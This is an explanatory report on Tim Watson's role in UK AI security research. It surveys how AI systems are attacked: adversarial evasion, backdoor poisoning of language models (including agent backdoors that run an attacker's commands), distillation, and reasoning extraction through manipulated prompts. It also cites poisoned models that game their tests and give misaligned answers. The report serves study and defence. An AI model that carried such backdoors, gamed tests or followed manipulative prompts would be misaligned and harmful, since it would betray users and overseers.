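# Tim Watson and the security of AI systems

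## Who is Tim Watson, and what has he said about securing AI?

Tim Watson is Professor of Cyber Security at Loughborough University in England. In January 2022 he also began to lead defence and security research at the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI. That programme came to include work on AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and their supply chain from deliberate attacks, such as tricking a system, tampering with the data it learns from, or stealing it. The programme and Watson's colleagues at the Turing have produced most of the public material on AI security connected with him, and very little of it is in his own words.

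### Career

By September 2014 Watson was running the Cyber Security Centre at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick. Alsop (2014), in *Trustworthy Software Initiative to be based at WMG's Cyber Security Centre*, reported that the centre was about to host a million-pound government programme to make everyday software more reliable. Watson still held the post in April 2017, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, recognised Warwick as a centre of excellence, according to the university's announcement, *UK Government's National Cyber Security Centre declares Warwick an official Academic Centre*. He had also consulted for large telecoms, power and transport companies, according to *Tim Watson*, a 2018 speaker biography from Dansk IT.

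He had moved to Loughborough University by January 2022, when he became the Turing's programme director for defence and security. The Turing post was a part-time secondment, and he continued to direct Loughborough's Cyber Security Centre. In February 2024 the Turing made him one of four Directors of Science and Innovation, responsible for defence and national security. Loughborough announced the appointment in *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed as one of four new ... directors*.

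It is unclear whether Watson still holds the Turing post. In July 2026 Loughborough University's *Professor Tim Watson*, an entry in its directory of experts for journalists, still listed him as Director of Defence and Security at the Turing. But London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery*, an undated speaker biography, lists Jeffery, a former government official, as Co-Director of Defence and National Security there. That title implies a second director, who may be Watson. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) also used it in July, in an advertisement for a post reporting to an unnamed "Co-Director D&NS". The Loughborough entry may be out of date, but it is fairly safe to say that Watson led the Turing's defence work from January 2022 until at least December 2024, when a podcast introduced him as its director.

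### What an attacker can aim at in an AI system

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can try to enter it, influence it or extract something from it. For a bank's website, this includes the login page, the server behind it and the staff who hold the passwords. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early research agenda, predicted that AI systems would make up a growing share of the attack surface as people put them to critical uses. This is partly because AI systems run on servers and have passwords, like other systems, and partly because of how models acquire their behaviour.

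In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule. In machine learning the programmer writes a formula with blanks in it, and a procedure called training fills the blanks with numbers, using examples. Those numbers are the model's weights. Take an invented case, much simpler than any real one. A power company wants an alarm that goes off when a town's electricity demand looks wrong for the weather, and it uses this model:

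$$\text{expected demand} = w_0 + w_1 \times \text{temperature}$$

Suppose the company recorded demand of 500 megawatts at 0°C and 400 megawatts at 10°C. Training then gives w₀ = 500 and w₁ = −10, because those values fit the records exactly. At 5°C the model predicts 450 megawatts. The company sets the alarm to sound whenever actual demand differs from the prediction by more than 30 megawatts, so a reading of 520 megawatts on a 5°C day sets it off.

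An attacker who wants that 520 to pass unnoticed could change the 500 in the records to 600 before training. Training would then give w₀ = 600 and w₁ = −20, so the model would predict 500 megawatts at 5°C and the alarm would not sound. Overwriting the two weights in the finished model has the same effect. So does tampering with the thermometer so that it reports 0°C, because the unaltered model predicts 500 megawatts at that temperature. An attacker who only copies the two weights can work out that anything up to 480 will get through on a 5°C day. None of these attacks changes the program's code, so a reviewer who read it would find nothing wrong.

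Large models work on the same principle with millions or billions of weights. If *f* is the model, *w* its weights, and each of the *n* training examples pairs an input *x* with a recorded answer *y*, training looks for the weights that make the average error as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *L* measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer. The sum includes every example, so anyone who can alter examples has some influence over the weights. How much influence they have, and how little effort it takes, has to be measured by experiment. With two weights, a person can look at the result and notice that it seems odd, but nobody can do that by eye with a billion.

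A draft chapter on AI research and national security, posted online by drsezzer, gives a longer list of differences. Watson does not appear to have written it, and it does not quote him. Training data such as biometric records or satellite images is worth stealing for its own sake, but drsezzer expects thieves to prefer the model because it is a smaller file and so easier to smuggle out. Testing is also difficult, because people often use machine learning where no one can write down the correct answer for every input, and some models give different outputs for the same input. It is also hard to trace why a large model produced a particular result. These problems make faults harder to find and deliberate tampering harder to tell from an ordinary fault.

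The draft also points to the supply chain, meaning the outside code, hardware and data that go into a system. AI developers rely on specialised libraries and chips that have had less security testing than standard tools. That is a real weakness, but AI seems to differ from ordinary software here only in degree. drsezzer's example of a weakness planted years ahead is the backdoor in xz, an ordinary compression tool. Ordinary programs also depend on data that someone might corrupt. However, a corrupted training example can change the rule a system follows, while a corrupted entry in a payroll database produces a wrong payslip without changing how pay is calculated.

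*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes SAFE, a US military research programme to build computers that would shut out the type of flaw behind Heartbleed, a programming mistake found in 2014 that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. Such a computer would not protect against the altered temperature record, because that attack exploits no mistake in the program. The computer would still carry out the training on the false data.

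### Protecting AI, and using AI to protect

The power company's alarm can also illustrate the difference between three kinds of work that people often confuse. One is AI for cyber defence, which uses AI to protect something else. The alarm would be an example if the company installed it to catch intruders who have broken into the control system and are switching equipment on and off. Another is AI security, which protects the AI itself, in this case by keeping attackers away from the records, the weights and the thermometer.

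AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone is attacking them. Suppose the company lets the model cut off supply by itself when the alarm sounds. A heatwave then reaches 38°C, far outside the records used in training. The formula predicts demand of 120 megawatts, just as the whole town switches on its air conditioning. The alarm sounds, the model cuts the power, and a hospital loses electricity without any attack. If an attacker had caused the same blackout by faking the temperature, it would have been a failure of both security and safety, so the two fields overlap.

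AI for cyber defence and AI security are also connected, because each model that a company installs to protect its network is another model that an attacker can try to fool. But people who build defensive AI don't necessarily study attacks on it, so any work Watson has done on defensive AI doesn't by itself show that he has studied AI security.

### His research

Most of the projects that Loughborough University lists for Watson are about protecting things other than AI. For GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, he has worked on "AI-based synthetic environments and user simulators". Such tools typically imitate a computer network and its users, so that researchers can rehearse attacks and defences without risk to a live system. For the Ministry of Defence he has studied automated defence, insider threats and ways to counter improvised bombs. The Foreign Office funded research on smart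 cities, vehicles and anomaly detection (spotting unusual activity), and UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, supported work on critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. He also chairs the research excellence board of PETRAS, a UK research consortium on the security of connected devices, according to *Tim Watson*, a biography from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT).

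Automated defence and anomaly detection are the clearest cases of AI for cyber defence here, at least where they use machine learning. The synthetic environments use AI as a tool and could serve either purpose, since one could test a defensive model in them or test attacks on that model. Infrastructure protection is a much older subject than today's AI. Insider threat bears on AI security because an employee with access can copy a model's weights, but Watson's 2018 papers on insiders are about information security in organisations generally.

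His publications follow the same pattern. He co-wrote a paper on neural networks for detecting network intrusions in 2010. Loughborough University's *Publications for Tim Watson* includes two 2017 papers on detecting web attacks, a 2023 paper on keeping drone communications resilient "with (or without)" a form of machine learning, and a 2025 paper on how people and machines might share the work of autonomous cyber defence. No title in the list names an attack on an AI model. The closest is probably *Data Fidelity: Security's Soft Underbelly* (2017), which Watson wrote with Char Sample, Carsten Maple and three others. Whether data can be trusted matters to AI security, but people in security were asking that question long before they worried about training sets. A 2025 paper on what digital twins (detailed computer models of physical systems) offer to attackers is also close. It considers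 a model as a target, but a digital twin need not involve any machine learning.

The list shows that attacks on AI have not been the main subject of Watson's published work. Titles are weak evidence of what a paper covers, though, and a paper on autonomous defence may well spend pages on how an intruder would fool the defending model.

### His public statements

When he became director in February 2024, Watson said he looked forward to working with colleagues to "help make the world safer through the application of AI and data science". He called protecting people and the places where they live vitally important work. He was talking about using AI to protect people and places, and did not mention attacks on AI. The only remark about the risks of new technology in Loughborough University's announcement came from Dan Parsons, a pro vice-chancellor there.

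In 2023, Darktrace, which sells AI for cyber security, agreed to fund five doctoral posts at Loughborough under Watson and his colleague Iain Phillips. Watson spoke of "enhancing knowledge in the area of AI and cyber security" and of training skilled people for industry. It was again Parsons who, in Loughborough University's report of the deal, talked of harnessing AI in "secure and resilient ways".

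His older remarks are about software and physical systems. In 2014 he told Alsop that there were concerns about the quality of the software that daily life depends on, and that "we have not seen significant improvements". In 2017, in the University of Warwick's announcement, he described his centre's task as protecting "the digitally-controlled physical spaces that we all now inhabit". Watson does not argue in these remarks or in the 2024 statement that AI is the next layer of untrustworthy software in the nation's infrastructure, though he may believe it and the statements could be combined to suggest it.

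The most promising place to look for more is a podcast episode, *Episode 1: What does AI mean for the security space?*, which the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism released in December 2024. Watson appeared in it with David Wells, a security consultant. It runs for 34 minutes, according to a podcast directory, and so is far longer than any of his press quotations. The published description covers AI's role in national security, its challenges and opportunities, and how it might change the threats facing Europe, but quotes neither guest. The series is about terrorism, mainly what terrorists and the people who fight them can do with AI. Attacks on AI could well have come up under "challenges", but nothing in the description shows that they did. The Alan Turing Institute's website for its AI UK conference has a biography of Watson but no text of a talk.

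None of Watson's quoted statements, from 2014 to 2024, addresses attacks on AI systems. This is weak evidence of what he thinks, because most of the statements are a few sentences welcoming a grant or an appointment, and research for GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence often isn't made public. Public officials could discuss the subject, however. Cameron (2023), then head of the NCSC, explained in a speech at the policy institute Chatham House how her organisation thought about the challenges of securing AI.

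The Alan Turing Institute's defence programme took up AI security. The institute advertised for recruits to a team working on AI security with government partners, in *Data Scientist, Defence and National Security*. In 2024 it put out a call for AI security research, and that November it joined the Laboratory for AI Security Research as a partner. Plexal's *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London* describes the laboratory as a public-private venture. By August 2025 the institute had agreed, under government pressure, to do more defence work generally, as Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025).

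## How can an AI system be attacked, and how well do the attacks work?

In 2024, the defence programme that Watson directed offered UK universities and research institutes between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for work on AI security. Its call for proposals, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, covers model security, data security, learning security, AI and cyber security, and the evaluation of advanced models. The programme issued the call in its own name, so it isn't evidence of Watson's personal views.

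Many of the topics are open questions, so the call is a fair guide to what the programme considered unsolved. On model security, the institute asked whether anyone could tell from a model's behaviour alone that an attacker had altered its weights. On data security, it asked how to protect training data without making the model much less accurate or much slower. On learning security, it asked whether the way a model's error changes with its weights could reveal poisoned data. It also wanted work on small devices, monitoring, and provenance, meaning a checkable record of where a model and its data came from.

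The institute wanted a theorist to lead each project and preferred mathematical solutions to experimental results. This makes sense because a proof could cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while an experiment shows only that a defence survived the attacks someone tried. But the best evidence on how well attacks work is still experimental.

### Evasion

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. The faked thermometer in the power company's alarm was one example, but that attacker had to misreport the temperature by five degrees, which somebody might notice. An image has thousands of inputs instead of one, and an attacker who changes all of them slightly can do as much damage without anyone seeing a difference.

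Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula for finding such changes:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

*x* is the original input, *x′* is the altered one (the adversarial example), and *L* is the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives how fast the error grows as each value in *x* increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every value changes by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error.

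Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. An attacker who wants a "yes" raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each of the others by 0.02. Every change adds 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the score, so the total shift is:

$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 2$$

An input that scored −1 now scores +1, which flips the answer. With only 10 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by 0.02. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the 1,000-input model's score by about 0.06. This is why a model can cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker.

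Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the formula to work on them too. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, changing the brightness of each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such images, but one of the researchers' networks misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Attackers don't always need the weights of the model they want to fool. Images made using one network fooled a differently trained one 40.9% of the time.

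Evasion also works with physical objects. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* mentions a little graffiti on a road sign that fools a driverless car, and a pair of coloured spectacles that defeats face recognition. With a chatbot, the altered input is a carefully worded prompt. Making models bigger doesn't reliably help. The Turing's call cites a finding that more capable versions of Google's Gemini resisted some automated attacks better but were easier to fool with attacks that rely on meaning.

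The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers produce altered inputs during training and teach the model the right answers to them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(x')$$

The model trained on new altered images made as its weights changed, so it always trained against its current weaknesses. Its error rate on altered images of digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

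This protection makes models less accurate when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the hardened model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Its accuracy drops to 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 3%. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the most robust model gets 78.80% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. Under an attack half as strong as the one on CIFAR-10, the robust model's accuracy falls to 62.12%.

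Some of the gap is because the hardened models often use weaker designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the gap averaged 8.5 percentage points. The newest hardened models in the comparison date from 2024, so better ones may exist. However, these scores cover only small changes spread over the whole picture, whereas a sticker on a road sign is a large change to a small part of it.

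Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, and a company that sorts holiday photos would probably be foolish to make it. The Turing called for research on such trade-offs and described existing reporting of them as "ad hoc and patchy at best".

### Poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Often this is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the alarm example, the attacker changed one of two records, which was half the training data. Nobody can change half of the internet, so one question in the 2024 call was how much data an attacker would need to control.

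In October 2025 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the Turing published a study of one simple attack, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Watson is not a co-author. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random gibberish, so that a model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

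The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. The passages without the trigger were a control, to check that the trigger caused any gibberish and the model wasn't simply broken. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

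The number of documents stayed the same while the amount of clean text grew. Developers commonly use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight. The 250 documents had about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 together, so in a model with *N* weights their share of the data is:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20N}$$

The share halves whenever the model doubles in size. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share. The last column of this table shows how many documents the attacker would need if that were true.

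| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, similarly found that among 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from bad data more quickly. Another probable reason is that a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text teaches the model nothing different about it.

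Souly and colleagues taught the models to produce gibberish because it is easy to measure, but gibberish is fairly harmless. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions backdoors that leak sensitive data, but none of the models trained from scratch learned anything like that. The largest of these models was small by current standards, and none received the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers trained a different poisoned model on more clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

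They did test a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, by teaching a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference. But companies usually choose their own fine-tuning data, so an outsider has less chance to tamper with it.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous backdoor survives later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text in the user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare trigger, the figure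 was 10.5%. Tests of general ability did not reveal the backdoor.

So clean training afterwards doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 2025 study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

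Researchers also disagree on how much the low number helps an attacker. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the study at the Turing, said in written remarks quoted by The Independent that creating 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles would be "relatively easy". Anthropic, in its account of the study, argued that the hard part is getting a document into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. It added that defenders act after the attacker and can inspect both the data and the model. Although the articles are easy to write, Wikipedia's editors and the developer's filters may keep them out of the training data.

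The main defence is to control the training data by preferring trusted sources and screening out suspicious text. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to be nearly perfect because so little poisoned text is enough. That seems too strong for the gibberish attack, which failed with 100 poisoned documents. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left only that many and stopped the attack. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 96% of them.

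Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data that does almost nothing alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. Screening a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it can therefore miss the poison. In one experiment, they took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all "7". The rest of the data was correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. A network trained on this data read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

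Every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the poisoned batch has a patch, so the network can fit the labels by linking "7" to the shape of those digits or to the patch. The clean images rule out the shape, which leaves the patch. When the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s was added instead, the figure fell to 6.2%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the rise.

The effect also occurs in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy used German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for no others. In another experiment, the poisoned data showed a model gaming its tests. Adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned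 answers (roughly, harmful or hostile ones) from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the fraction *T* of the behaviour that a model picks up:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *T* is 3% without clean data, 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and 3% if the clean data is unrelated. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the match between 76% and the measured 72% is weak evidence for it because the researchers chose the constants.

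Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments fine-tuned two small language models. Nobody has shown the same effect in training from scratch on web text, where Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference either way. Still, a developer who buys or downloads a batch of fine-tuning data can't establish that it's safe by testing it on its own.

### Theft and leakage

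An attacker may also want to take something from a model without changing it. A thief could copy the file that holds the alarm's two weights. A thief who can't reach the file could request the model's predictions at 0°C and 10°C, get 500 and 400 megawatts, and work out both weights from those. Querying a large model only provides material for training a substitute, not the exact copy that stealing the file gives.

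A copy of a model, whether stolen as a file or built from the model's answers to questions, helps an attacker with evasion. The gradient formula needs weights, and the copy supplies them, so the attacker can prepare altered inputs in private. Some of these will fool the original even if the copy is imperfect. Companies can protect the file by encrypting it and limiting who can access it. Copying through questions is harder to prevent because companies sell access to the model's answers.

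In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have looked unusual. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to distill Claude.

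The US government made a broader accusation in September. According to a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic named, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. This adds weight to Anthropic's account, though the agencies probably relied partly on the American companies' own records. The agencies also concluded that distillation greatly shortened the copiers' development time, but we can't tell by how much from the number of exchanges.

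These attacks don't require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated a model into reproducing its protected reasoning, which it produces before an answer and which OpenAI withholds from users. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. The reasoning is valuable to someone copying the model because it contains the steps as well as the result.

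Developers have therefore tried to make the reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a cut of 90 to 99% for reasoning in particular. At OpenAI, the success rate of test attacks fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). These figures don't show which company is better protected, because Anthropic's are estimates of what real copiers still get and OpenAI's come from internal tests. Copiers can still train on the final answers, which customers need to see.

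Model inversion targets the training data instead of the model. The alarm's formula fits its two records exactly, so an attacker who has the weights and knows that one recorded day was at 10°C can calculate that day's demand, 400 megawatts. If the company had used a year of records, the formula would give only a typical value for that temperature. But large models have enough weights to memorise individual examples. In its 2024 call, the Alan Turing Institute judged that attacks reconstructing training data from weights worked only on simpler models, but were improving rapidly. It asked whether mathematicians could guarantee that a model resists inversion, and which design features would make that possible.

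The main defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, which adds random noise, usually during training, so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the institute asked how much protection a model could have while remaining useful. Suppose noise changed the alarm's prediction at 10°C from 400 to 420 megawatts. The attacker would have the wrong figure for that day, but a harmless reading of 385 would set off the alarm, because it is more than 30 megawatts below the new prediction.

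## How serious is the danger in infrastructure and defence?

When an AI model helps to run a power network or pick out military targets, a mistake can kill people, not just lose a little money as a shop's bad sales forecast would. Some governments will work for months or years to cause such a mistake. Criminals usually need an attack to be profitable, but a government at war may spend far more on blacking out a city than anyone could earn from doing it.

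Infrastructure operators also struggle to fix weaknesses they already know about. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a research post on old control equipment in sectors such as energy and water. Operators can't patch or upgrade this equipment without risking an interruption or invalidating its safety certificate.

Many organisations also buy their models. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reported on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for CETaS, the Turing's security research centre. Some people in defence and security worried about the supply chains behind bought products, the origin of the data and the sites that hold government data.

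### A sensor model from supplier to operation

Part 5 of the Turing's 2024 call for research covers many of these practical problems, including models small enough to run inside industrial sensors. Suppose a water company buys a device that watches its pumps. In this invented example, the supplier's model combines vibration *v* and temperature *t*, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and stops the pump if the score is above 5:

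$$\text{score} = 0.6v + 0.4t$$

The device has a cheap chip and a small battery, so the supplier compresses the model. One way to do this is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Here the supplier rounds both weights to the nearest half:

$$\text{compressed score} = 0.5v + 0.5t$$

A pump with a failing bearing reads 6 on both the vibration and temperature scales. The original and compressed models both give it a score of 6 and stop it. An attacker who wants the pump to keep running until it breaks has to bring the score down to 5. If the attacker fakes only the vibration reading, it must be lowered by 1.67 with the original model and by 2 with the compressed one. If the attacker fakes only the temperature reading, it must be lowered by 2.5 with the original and by 2 with the compressed one. Compression has made the vibration attack harder and the temperature attack easier.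 The Alan Turing Institute described the evidence on whether quantised models resist attack better or worse as mixed, and asked whether anyone could derive the relationship mathematically.

Suppose the supplier tests the original model by cutting the temperature reading by 2.2. The score is 5.12, the pump stops and the model passes. The compressed model gives 4.9, so the pump keeps running. The supplier's test report would accurately describe the original model, but the water company is using the compressed one. The call raises the same problem for the most advanced models, namely whether the results of an expensive evaluation still hold after someone compresses or fine-tunes the model.

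The water company therefore needs different checks at different stages:

| Stage | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier trains the model | Provenance: compare the model with the records of its data and training | Poisoned data that the records list as genuine |
| Supplier compresses it and converts it for the chip | Repeat the attack tests on the converted version | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |
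| Company receives it | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the supplier's | Tampering before the supplier took the fingerprint |
| Device runs on site | Monitoring: record readings and scores, and look for odd changes | False readings that look normal |
| Supplier sends an update | Compare the new weights with the old ones, and test again | Sabotage that looks like ordinary fine-tuning |

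Provenance is the hardest of these. The institute asked how far anyone can confirm that a supplier trained a model on the data it names, and whether a buyer could reconstruct a model's "family tree" of earlier versions. The water company could check a two-weight model by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but large models cost too much to train twice, and two runs rarely produce identical weights. The call also cites research on backdoors introduced when software converts a finished model to run on a particular chip, which can happen even if the supplier's data and weights are clean.

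The institute had already worked on detecting attacks from a model's inputs and outputs, and wanted to know what else defenders should record when they can see inside the model. The pump's formula has almost no intermediate values to record, but a neural network has many, and an attack might disturb them while the final answer looks ordinary. Someone can also open a sensor on an unattended site and copy or change its model's weights. Encryption would help, but according to the call it may be difficult on such small devices.

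As with the hardened image models, protection has a drawback. If the company stopped pumps at a score of 4 instead of 5, an attacker would have to cut the temperature reading by 4 instead of 2. But pumps with a little harmless wear would also stop, and these needless stops might harm the water supply more than a rare attack. Besides accuracy, the institute wanted researchers to consider fairness, the extra computing for each reading and how long a protection lasts.

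### Military targets

Unlike a sensor bolted to a pump, which measures the same pump every day, a drone sees a tank from changing heights and angles and in changing light. This makes things harder for an attacker as well as for the model. *Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023), a CETaS article on whether the threat was overhyped, gives this as its main reason for doubt. Patrick Hinton, a British Army officer, had just finished a fellowship at RUSI, a defence think tank.

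Watson began by imagining a squadron of fighter jets that target-recognition software overlooks because of coloured patches on the aircraft. Researchers had mostly tested such patches by pasting them onto still images. In a more realistic experiment he described, the patterns were part of the camouflage paint on a moving vehicle, and AI models still recognised the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The same research concluded that a patch would need to be as big as a football field to be truly deceptive, which only a valuable, stationary target would justify.

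This is good evidence that patches won't hide a moving tank from a drone's video camera. It also counts against Hinton's scenario, since a patch the size of a football field won't fit on a fighter jet. It is weaker evidence about satellites, because a satellite may take only a few pictures as it passes, and a model that recognises a vehicle only once every few seconds needs many.

Hinton reported that a specialised attack can overcome any defence, but he thought good design and cleaning up the input could deal with most attacks. He also pointed out that the owner of a poisoned model can't patch it like ordinary software and has to retrain it from an earlier, clean version.

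The biggest change since 2023 is that companies have connected language models to email, databases and customer accounts, and let them act. An attacker can target these systems by typing, so camera angles are not an obstacle. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described how hackers got into well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to a new email address. Willison noted that this was hardly a trick, because Meta had given the bot the power to hand over accounts. The finding that attackers can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with 250 documents also came after Hinton's article, though neither development makes it easier to hide a tank.

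### Testing before use

Hinton mentioned image-recognition models that failed because the scene was a desert. An army therefore has to test its models in conditions like those in which it will fight. The Ministry of Defence has a trials unit for realistic tests, but Karner and colleagues found, based on one government interview, that some defence and security organisations lack the facilities to test AI adequately, especially in representative environments.

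Several interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence tests equipment generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Assurance means checking that a system does what it should and nothing that it shouldn't. Some thought that suppliers have a conflict of interest when they vouch for the safety of their own products. Outside testers could help, but there is no certification scheme that buyers can use to identify good ones.

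The ministry has also set up a Model Arena, where suppliers compete to demonstrate their models. This may help it choose between models, but Karner and colleagues note that AI that forms part of a larger system, such as a targeting model, is difficult to test this way. Buying is also slow. One official said that "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks", because that would produce one model a decade.

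The intelligence agencies seem to be further ahead. One interviewee said that assurance there was "generally done well". GCHQ built and published Bailo, a central store for models and their documentation, where each model's record goes through technical and policy reviews. Organisations can use Bailo to keep provenance records, but someone still has to verify them.

Fifteen interviews are a small sample, and some were with companies that may hope to sell assurance. The study is also about assurance in general, not only resistance to attack.

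### Are ordinary break-ins the larger danger?

Sceptics can also argue that attackers have easier options than fooling a model. In Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Security Webinar* (2025), Rachel Finn of the consultancy Trilateral Research presented a slide that put AI-specific attacks at 18% of "overall attacks" and described conventional security failures as the real danger. The webinar was for businesses and had a Turing contact address, but the estimate isn't Turing's or Watson's. Finn took the figure from a 2024 LinkedIn article by Caleb Sima, a security specialist, and the slide gives no sample, period or definition.

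It is unclear what the 18% is a share of. If "overall attacks" means all cyberattacks, the figure is surprisingly high, given how much ordinary fraud and ransomware there is. But the slide quotes Sima on "companies and software working with AI", so he probably counted only incidents involving those.

The definition of "AI-specific" matters just as much. According to DZone, a website for software developers, the security company CodeWall found an ordinary database weakness in Lilli, a consultancy's chatbot. The weakness let CodeWall reach the 95 sets of instructions that controlled Lilli's answers, and an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. This could be classed as a conventional flaw because of how CodeWall got in, or as AI-specific because an attack would have damaged the AI. If 18 incidents in a list of 100 were classed as AI-specific and 20 of the rest were like this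 one, counting those 20 as AI-specific would raise the share from 18% to 38%.

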